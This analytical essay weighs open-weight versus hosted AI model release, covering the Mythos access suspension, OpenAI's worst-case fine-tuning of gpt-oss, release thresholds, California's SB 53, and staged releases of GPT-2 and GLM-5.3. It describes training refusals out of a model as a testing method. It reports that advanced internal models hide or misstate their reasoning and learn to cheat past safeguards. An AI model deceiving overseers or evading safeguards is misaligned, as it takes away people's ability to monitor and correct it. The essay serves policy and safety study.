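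On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, apparently because it had learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. About two weeks later the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and all access returned the next day. Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models to test before release.

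Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the jailbreak had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could find. If that is right, the order was a temporary mistake, and users lost 19 days of service. If the government was right, the order stopped a dangerous use of the model worldwide almost at once. Neither outcome would have been possible with downloadable weights. Even with a hosted model, though, cutting off access only stops further misuse and cannot undo an attack that has already happened.

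Supporters of open weights can draw a different lesson. Amodei complains that developers who publish weights lose the power to revoke access, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that supporters see this as a strength. Nobody can take a downloaded model away from a hospital or a small firm. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* calls the choice of who may use frontier models a new form of power, and expresses discomfort with a private company holding so much of it. The consent argument applies here too, since the people who lose access have usually had no say either.

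### Amodei's position in July 2026

After Anthropic declined to sign the July letter defending open weights, critics accused it of wanting a ban. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among those who suspected the company of using safety to protect its business.

Amodei answered in a post for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His greatest worry was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing anything. His second was misuse and misalignment, which he wrote may be a greater risk with open weights than with closed models because safeguards and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can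 withdraw the weights. But he added that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them.

He wanted governments to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and to stop companies from copying leading models by training on their outputs at industrial scale. He also asked for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The testing would have to be global to be effective, and he thought China might agree to limited cooperation because it has its own reasons to fear biological weapons.

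Amodei disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology, a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wanted this worry tested, and did not want anyone to decide in advance whether open models are more dangerous.

Amodei's position is therefore milder than the view that unbounded harm is a reason to withhold, but he does not say in his post whether a developer should be allowed to publish a model's weights when a test finds no clear danger and also fails to rule one out. The views in this debate differ most on this case. Tests of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 gave roughly this result, and Anthropic released both as hosted models.

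### Staff who doubt that some models can ever be released

By late 2026, some people inside the leading companies had gone further than their employers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, and whether to train new ones at all.

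They mostly fear misalignment. Models trained by reward get better at cheating for a higher score, which can include getting around safeguards. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version. A developer whose models do this has lost one of its main ways to find out how much harm they could cause.

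OpenAI, which had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The spokesperson also said that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed part of one recent model's training to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and the report does not establish what share of the staff agree with them. Still, they know the models better than outsiders do, and their warning could hurt the companies they work for. Anthropic's reply also identifies a weakness in withholding, which does little about misalignment in a system that the company relies on. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) described an Anthropic system called "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release but used heavily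 for coding and for generating data. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* notes that some people consider even this internal use a considerable risk.

### Whether the rule forbids everything

The obvious objection to withholding a model until its developer can bound the harm is that this rule would block every release, because tests cannot prove a model safe. Anthropic argued something similar in June, when it said that recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new deployments across the industry. If Greenblatt is right that withholding also carries a risk of catastrophe, the rule may forbid withholding too, in which case it could not help anyone choose between the two.

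Supporters can reply by narrowing the rule, most simply by applying it only above some level of capability, as Amodei and Bengio both do. The maker of a small translation model would then not have to prove anything. This removes most of the absurd cases, but the tests used to apply the threshold may underestimate a model's capability, and someone may later fine-tune a published model past the threshold.

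Another way to narrow the principle is to require stronger evidence for steps that nobody can reverse. Anthropic could then host Fable 5 with imperfect safeguards, because it could watch for misuse and switch the model off, but it could not publish the weights on the same evidence. This seems the most defensible form of the principle, since it requires caution where a mistake would be permanent. It should also account for the irreversible things a misaligned model can do while its developer is still hosting it.

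A developer could also require a specific and credible route to disaster before withholding a model. That rule would have justified withholding Mythos Preview but not GPT-2. However, it doesn't account for dangers nobody has thought of, which are part of the reason for wanting a precautionary rule.

A developer can withhold a model until a specific condition is met. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview while defenders repaired software and the company built safeguards. For biological weapons, Greenblatt thinks that much better screening of DNA orders, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, though not from models that can speed up weapons research. A developer could wait for that screening and then reconsider. A condition is harder to name for the models that worry staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, because researchers have not found a reliable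 way to control them, and Mills reports that insiders disagree about whether a reliable way exists.

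## The view that a worst-case test should decide

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test how dangerous the model could become by trying to make a copy of it dangerous. Researchers call this test malicious fine-tuning. The developer removes the copy's refusals, trains it to be as good as possible at something harmful, and measures the result. If the copy stays below a limit set in advance, the developer publishes the original weights.

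People who favour the test care about the worst outcome, just like those who would withhold any model whose potential harm is unbounded. But they want to measure that outcome, and they accept releasing a model if the result is good enough.

The main argument for testing an altered copy is that tests of the released version can be nearly meaningless. Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. But an attacker can train the refusals away, so a developer can learn little from those rates about what an attacker could do. Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing a necessary step before an open-weight release. They also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so ordinary tests probably mislead most about the most capable models.

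### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed that this attacker could not build an equally good model from scratch, which makes sense because anyone who could would gain little from OpenAI's release. They played the attacker using OpenAI's own most effective training methods.

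OpenAI altered the model in two ways. First, it rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero and left the model's general abilities intact. Second, it made the model more skilled in a dangerous field. For biology, it trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist questions. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI did not release the altered copies.

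The researchers then compared the results with those of o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and three open-weight models from Chinese companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests.

### What the test found

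The table shows how the altered copy did on OpenAI's four biology tests. The human scores come from Wallace's group and from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's description of the model and its safety tests.

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against rival open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Above their score of about 20% | Worse | No clear difference |
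| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | Above a strong expert (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Below their score of 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Below a strong expert (36.4%) | Worse | Better |

(A "strong expert" here is one who scored higher than 80 percent of the experts tested.)

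The long questions show most clearly why testers alter the model. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered copy beat the experts. Anyone who tested only the released version would have learned nothing about the model's ability to answer these questions.

The altered copy did worse than experts at finding out why a laboratory procedure had failed, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. OpenAI's two documents describe the experts' 54 percent score differently. Wallace's group call it the score of a strong expert, while the model card describes it as the consensus of 19 scientists and gives a median of 42 percent. The model scored below both numbers, so the difference doesn't affect this result, but it would matter for a model that scored 50 percent.

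On the four tests with SecureBio, the altered copy scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search. According to the model card, SecureBio found the altered copy less reliable and less thorough than o3.

In cybersecurity the extra training barely helped. On professional-level challenges the altered copy scored three points below o3, and its gain over the original model was within the margin of error. No model completed any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without help. Wallace's group imply that some succeeded when given hints, but the model card reports that none did. Removing refusals could not improve the original model's score because it had never refused these tasks. The original model failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon on promising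 approaches.

The researchers also estimated how far an attacker could get by trying repeatedly. They fitted this formula to their results:

share of challenges solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt. The exponent α is 1 if the attempts are independent and smaller if the model tends to fail in the same way each time. In an invented example where p is 5 percent, reaching a 75 percent success rate takes about 27 attempts if α is 1 and about 730 if α is 0.5. For the real model, the researchers estimated that solving 75 percent of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but repeated failures on someone else's network would probably expose the attacker.

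### From the scores to the decision to release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached the High level in biology or cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI also assessed marginal risk by asking whether publishing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, which came out during testing. It found that on most of the biology tests some other open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This reassuring result depended partly on what two other companies had just published, unlike the finding that gpt-oss was below High.

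Wallace's group wrote in August 2025 that the results had "contributed to our decision to release" the model. In the version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, they wrote instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited. The later claim is stronger because the tests measured what the model could do, not how much damage people would do with it.

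Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the AI testing organisation METR, and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has studied AI hacking. They saw an early draft and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. The review improved the test, but OpenAI still designed it, ran it and decided what to do about the result.

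### Errors in the comparison and in the ceiling

The comparison with rival open models was uneven, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but did not do the same to the others, as an attacker could. The study therefore underestimated the rivals' worst-case capabilities, as Wallace's group acknowledge, and so overstated the harm that gpt-oss would add. Correcting this would strengthen the case for release. The researchers reduced the problem somewhat by also comparing the unaltered gpt-oss, without web search, with its rivals.

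The correction might be smaller than it looks, because some models may be easier to fine-tune or run than others. If gpt-oss is unusually easy to fine-tune, releasing it could add more harm than a comparison of scores suggests. The researchers list this among the factors they did not measure.

The estimate of the model's absolute ceiling may also be too low. Wallace's group had only a small, incomplete set of training data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model fairly simple tools, although other researchers have got better results by having several copies of a model divide up a task. An attacker might also teach the model the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Wallace's group saw some evidence that this would not bring quick gains, but they did not try it.

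This problem gets worse with time, because people who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can still apply whatever methods exist in 2030. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge later. Tse and colleagues instead say that tampering tests give tighter upper bounds. They are right that such tests come closer to the worst case than ordinary tests do, but a better attacker can still exceed the result.

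OpenAI also left out the third dangerous ability it tracks, AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. Wallace's group thought that gpt-oss was far below the High level for this ability and that further fine-tuning was unlikely to change this much. Leaving it out was reasonable for gpt-oss because ordinary test results supported the decision, but a developer could not safely do the same for a model that was already good at AI research.

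Errors in comparing a model with its rivals do not cancel out errors in estimating the highest score it could reach. In an invented example, a developer sets a limit of 70. Its altered model scores 60 and an unaltered rival scores 55, so the model seems to add five points to what attackers can already get. Fine-tuning the rival would raise its score to 58 and cut the difference to two points. Two years later, better methods bring the developer's model to 75 and the rival to 74. The model still adds little, as the developer claimed, but it has passed the limit the developer expected it to stay below.

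A worst-case test also depends on the skill of the tester. OpenAI had access to some of the best training methods in the industry, but a less capable developer would probably get a lower score from the same model and so could release it more easily. A developer that claims to have passed therefore needs to describe the attacker it simulated. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they begin testing, much as medical researchers register their plans before a trial.

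### Thresholds in company frameworks

A developer can use a worst-case score to decide whether to release a model only if it has decided how much danger is too much. Many companies now set such limits in published safety frameworks, a practice that governments and companies established at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Zhang describes these frameworks as if-then commitments, in which the company applies specified safeguards if a model's abilities cross a specified threshold.

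OpenAI's framework has two levels, High for models that significantly increase an existing danger and Critical for models that create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the work of making a biological one without human help |
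| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

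OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model rated High, and for one rated Critical it also requires them during development. For biology, it measures a model's help against a fixed pre-AI baseline, the tools available in 2021.

Under the framework, publishing the weights of an existing model may require a new assessment, and testers should fine-tune a model if they expect attackers to be able to. But most of the safeguards OpenAI lists against malicious users, such as monitoring and restricting access to trusted people, require the company to host the model. The High threshold is therefore close to a practical limit on publishing weights, although OpenAI does not state such a rule. Wallace's group expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach High, and thought that releasing them safely would then require new methods.

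Tse and colleagues sort the results into three zones, with lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable for both the original model and the harmful versions people might make of it, so the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, and in the red zone, suspends it.

Reaching a threshold does not necessarily stop a hosted release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model it was developing, had reached Critical in cybersecurity. Under its 2025 framework, the company would halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some of the training for two weeks and delayed other parts. On September 1, it concluded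 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached Critical but that its safeguards were sufficient. It announced the release two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026).

Those safeguards would not have worked if OpenAI had released Astra's weights openly. In tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, and OpenAI relied on monitoring and restricted access to deal with the rest. The company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Someone with a copy of the weights could run the model without monitoring and train away the refusals.

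Thresholds also give less assurance because a company can revise its own just as its models reach them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026 as its models approached or crossed limits first outlined there. OpenAI was also tightening its safeguards, so the rewrite won't necessarily weaken the rules.

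### What the law counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm. The term covers a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

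OpenAI's framework sets a much higher threshold than California's law. It counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An attack by an unsupervised model that destroyed $5 billion of property would be catastrophic under California's definition but far too small to count as severe under OpenAI's. The law also covers a misaligned model that escapes control, whereas the gpt-oss test only simulated a human attacker.

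SB 53 excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model. This tests marginal risk against a baseline without AI, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's model gives it too.

The law does not specify what test score amounts to a catastrophic risk, or forbid developers from publishing a model that scores above a certain level. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess their own thresholds, and then follow it. They may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons. Zhang observes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about these risks rather than particular technical measures, and gives the European Union's AI Act as another example.

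### Whether a limit on scores limits harm

One objection is that a test score doesn't measure the amount of harm. A developer could keep every model below a certain score, and the damage could still grow as more people used them.

The choice of score can also be somewhat arbitrary. On OpenAI's test of practical biological knowledge, every model in the comparison beat the strong expert's 63 percent, but none beat the 80 percent earned by the experts' most common answer to each question. A developer could cite the same results to say that its model was better than experts or that it was not. Neither number is based on evidence about how many attacks would follow.

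OpenAI's framework addresses part of this objection by defining the thresholds as things a model could help people do in the real world. Test scores are only a sign that a model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for closer study, and it judges all the evidence together. Astra's perfect score on a public test of exploiting known software flaws did not settle whether it had reached a threshold, partly because the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI built a newer test and had experts assess the model against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks, which is much closer to real harm than a high test score is.

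A low score can also be informative even when a high one is not. If making a weapon requires correcting failed experiments, a novice will still fail with a model that cannot help with this, however well it answers other biology questions. An outside reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop its test on published lab procedures because it covered this skill imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, arguing that dropping it would leave a major gap. This is a good reason to use such tests, but the model's inability to help no longer prevents harm if the attacker can get the missing skill from a colleague or another model.

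Relying on judgement makes the thresholds more sensible but less strict. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a committee weighed the evidence well, the way they can check whether a model scored above 70. OpenAI's leadership may reject the committee's recommendation, and the company has a commercial interest in the decision.

A limit on test scores also does not cover dangers that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI reserves its closest tracking for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that this limits the framework to specific threats that people can name and measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. A test of the open model's own skill in biology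 or hacking would not show this danger.

RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before moving to each higher level of general intelligence. These limits would not depend on a list of particular threats, so they could catch a dangerous model even if nobody had foreseen what it would do. But OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text and is even further removed from actual damage than a biology test. OpenAI acknowledged that intelligence scores alone do not show whether people can control a model, and wanted developers to prove first that they could monitor its behaviour well enough. This cannot be proved for a model whose weights are public, because the developer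 cannot see what the copies are doing.

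## The view that release should proceed in steps

A worst-case test measures only the dangers somebody thought to test for. People who favour staged release hope to find the others by starting with a limited release, watching what happens, and then deciding whether to expand it.

OpenAI's experience gives this view some support. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that misuse of the company's hosted models often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. It also says that deploying models taught the company far more about safety than research alone could have.

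The term "staged release" covers two methods. A developer can publish successively stronger models, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, or give a single model to successively wider groups, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. OpenAI released weights from the start, so outsiders could alter the models freely, but the early models were weaker than the one OpenAI was worried about. Z.ai let people use the model that raised concern, but only on the company's terms until the last step. Under both methods, the developer can't observe unrestricted use of its strongest model until it can no longer withdraw that model.

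### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI built four versions, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters (weights). In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI held back the larger versions at first because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email, or automate abuse on social media. It published them over nine months.

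| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published | Readers' credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper on the model | Not given |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, for training detectors | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a model agreement for sharing weights | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing | 6.91 |

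Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation. It also worked with four outside institutions. Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories, the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, the University of Oregon looked for bias in it, and the University of Texas studied how well software could detect its text. In August, OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plan to publish the largest version.

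OpenAI found people discussing misuse but saw nobody writing code for it or carrying it out. The discussions had faded by May, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed them to press coverage of the original announcement. Going from 355 million to 774 million parameters raised the Cornell credibility score by 0.65, but going from 774 million to 1.5 billion raised it by only 0.19. OpenAI gave that small last gain as a reason to publish.

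The Middlebury researchers, however, fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a useful detector might need to be 99.9 to 99.99 percent accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing would flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts. OpenAI therefore had good evidence that people could misuse the model but very little evidence that anyone was doing so, and it published the full version in November.

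### Arguments about the GPT-2 release

Defenders of the process emphasise the time it allowed. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI wanted time to test for bias, to prepare for misuse, and for society to get used to such models.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later described the company's handling of GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution", in contrast to its present policy of learning from each system in use. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2019 report and later led policy work at the company, accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of the launch. The 2019 report does describe using what OpenAI learned from small models to decide about larger ones, which sounds much like the present policy.

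Other critics care more about the precedent OpenAI set by withholding GPT-2. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) treats that decision as the start of the company's retreat from fully open releases.

GPT-2 did little known harm, but this is weak evidence about staged release, because the record would look much the same whether the steps prevented misuse or there was never much to prevent. The delay also had a limited effect on what others could do. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other developers had published larger models. OpenAI kept to its original schedule partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

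The example lacked a stopping rule, because OpenAI said that bad news could change its plan but not how much bad news it would take. Solaiman and colleagues said they found it hard to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and they called for better ways to do it.

### Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026. The company had further trained the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, without building a new base model. In *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, the company wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

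The surprise was mostly about the model's ability to attack. Z.ai had deliberately trained it to find software flaws, and its score on CyberGym, which tests that skill, rose from 77.2 to 84.5 percent. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 percent. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 of 869 attack tasks within a six-hour limit, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2. The best closed American models were still much better at attack, scoring about 77 percent on ExploitBench and completing between 247 and 293 tasks on ExploitGym. Z.ai itself ran the three tests on GLM-5.3.

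According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company did not intend the jump in attack skill, which came from the model pursuing whatever rewards were available in training. A developer that publishes successive models can't assume the next one will be only slightly more dangerous than the last.

Z.ai offered hosted access to GLM-5.3 immediately but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the company reserved the most sensitive attack features for vetted security partners and added safeguards meant to reject malicious requests while allowing defensive testing. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

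Z.ai published the weights on the evening of August 28. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) quotes the company's Li Zixuan, who said it had used the two weeks for a comprehensive security evaluation. The model's description gives many test scores but no results from that evaluation, and it doesn't mention a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. So an outsider can't tell whether Z.ai found the model safe enough to publish or simply finished checking it.

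Z.ai kept one condition in the licence, which requires an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before it offers GLM-5.3 to others as a hosted service. The review may improve security at large cloud companies, but it doesn't apply to a criminal group running its own copy.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* reports that the company acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. The model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, along with three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones.

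Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with this level of cyber skill would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, because British and American government testers found in July that the open-weight model Kimi K3 could not achieve the most severe kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. That result is less reassuring about GLM-5.3, which scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, compared with 32.2 percent for Kimi K3.

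### The commercial explanation

Some observers thought Z.ai had a commercial reason to wait. MindStudio, an AI software vendor, notes that a company can charge for hosted access while interest in a new model is highest, before anyone can run the model without paying. Z.ai needed the money; eWeek quotes Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, as saying the firm was on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing". KrASIA adds that cybersecurity was a new selling point for the company, so warning about the model's skill also helped advertise it.

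The two explanations are compatible, and a two-week delay fits both. The timing gives slightly more reason for doubt, because Z.ai announced the approximate length of the delay before it did the evaluation, then kept to that schedule. A company willing to let the results decide might have done the same if the results were good, but it would have strengthened its case by publishing them or by saying beforehand what result would make it wait longer.

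### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

Later in 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a joint framework for open-weight models, in which Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai, so this is the company's account of its own decision.

The framework judges a release on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | How publishing weights changes it |
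|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, under what rules and with what oversight | People can run it anywhere without the developer watching |
| Threat source | Attackers, misalignment, human error and faulty combinations with other systems | Every kind of attacker gets access at once |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without safeguards | The relevant level is what a well-resourced attacker could draw out by fine-tuning |
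| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand harm and recover | Defenders can run and adapt the model too |

Tse's group consider a release unacceptable when environment, threats and capability together exceed what society can absorb. They do not set a separate limit for each dimension.

The argument for lower thresholds follows from the first three rows of the table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse a hosted model, and filters and account bans stop 900. If the developer publishes the weights, all 1,000 can go ahead, and more people may try. To keep the harm the same, the developer could publish only a model with which attempts succeed about a tenth as often. Tse and colleagues do not say how much lower the thresholds should be. They say developers might raise them over time if the many people studying open models get better at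 spotting threats.

The resulting judgement puts a model in the green zone (publish), the yellow zone (restrict or stage the release) or the red zone (suspend it). The developer of a green model must still provide ordinary documentation and make some effort to track its effects. A yellow model is acceptable only with extra measures, such as keeping it hosted or limiting access to selected people. If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, the framework leaves the response to others.

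Staged release is difficult for a model in the yellow zone. Publishing the weights removes most of the controls that made the model tolerable, so a developer should publish them only if the model has become green by then. For that to happen, either tests must show that the model is less dangerous than people feared, or society must become better able to cope with it. Z.ai has not shown which of these happened between August 14 and August 28.

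Tse's group leave loss of control off their list of risks for lack of evidence that open weights make it worse, but they say they would add it if such evidence appeared. They borrow their red lines from an earlier framework that does cover loss of control, so a model that crosses one of those lines would still be in the red zone. The omission only removes any extra caution for open weights. That may be a mistake, because once copies are running on thousands of separate machines, nobody can shut them all down. Waiting for evidence is also risky, because a developer would have to stop this harm quickly.

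### Structured access for vetted users

Many proposals include a step called structured access, in which selected people get more access than the public, usually under a contract and with monitoring. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives a detailed version. The company publishes its own open-weight models and is led by Mira Murati, who was at OpenAI during the GPT-2 release.

Thinking Machines would give defenders early hosted access so they can look for weaknesses and repair their systems. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, for example to build filters that detect attacks. Safety researchers would get access to the model's internal workings. The public would then get monitored access before the developer considered publishing the weights. The company says this sequence need not end in publication, and that a developer should take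 each step only when the evidence supports it.

Hosted fine-tuning deserves more attention than it usually gets because it is the closest reversible substitute for publishing the weights. The developer can see what people can do with an altered model while it is still possible to revoke their access. Hosted fine-tuning also allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access does, as Thinking Machines acknowledges.

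The company has not yet tested the whole sequence. Before it published the weights of its model Inkling, it ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and studied copies it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that Inkling would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models, which is a marginal-risk argument. For more capable models, it still has to decide what evidence would justify the next step, how to treat uncertainty, and what should make a developer stop. Solaiman and colleagues asked similar questions in 2019.

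Giving the weights to vetted partners is risky because a single leak has the same effect as publication. If each partner independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 percent with 10 partners and about 39 percent with 50. Weights can also leak when developers keep them on their own servers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI began by offering the image model as a hosted service.

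Partners may also hesitate to criticise a company that can cut off their access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests that a neutral board should choose who gets early access, which would also bring in a wider range of users. Z.ai selected its own partners. Vetting also takes work. OpenAI had to negotiate at length with each prospective partner for GPT-2, so a developer that wanted hundreds of partners would need a standard procedure, probably one that checks people once and then gives them access to several models.

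Transformer raises the possibility that developers will in future permanently restrict some weights to verified users. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using the hosted models that are best at attacking software. But Z.ai's restrictions effectively ended once anyone could download the model.

### What a short interval can teach

Waiting to publish a model's weights can reduce uncertainty only if something might happen in the meantime that would change the decision. This is realistic for common problems. Thousands of users will quickly find out whether a model gives bad medical advice or ignores instructions, and the developer can correct the problem before publishing the weights.

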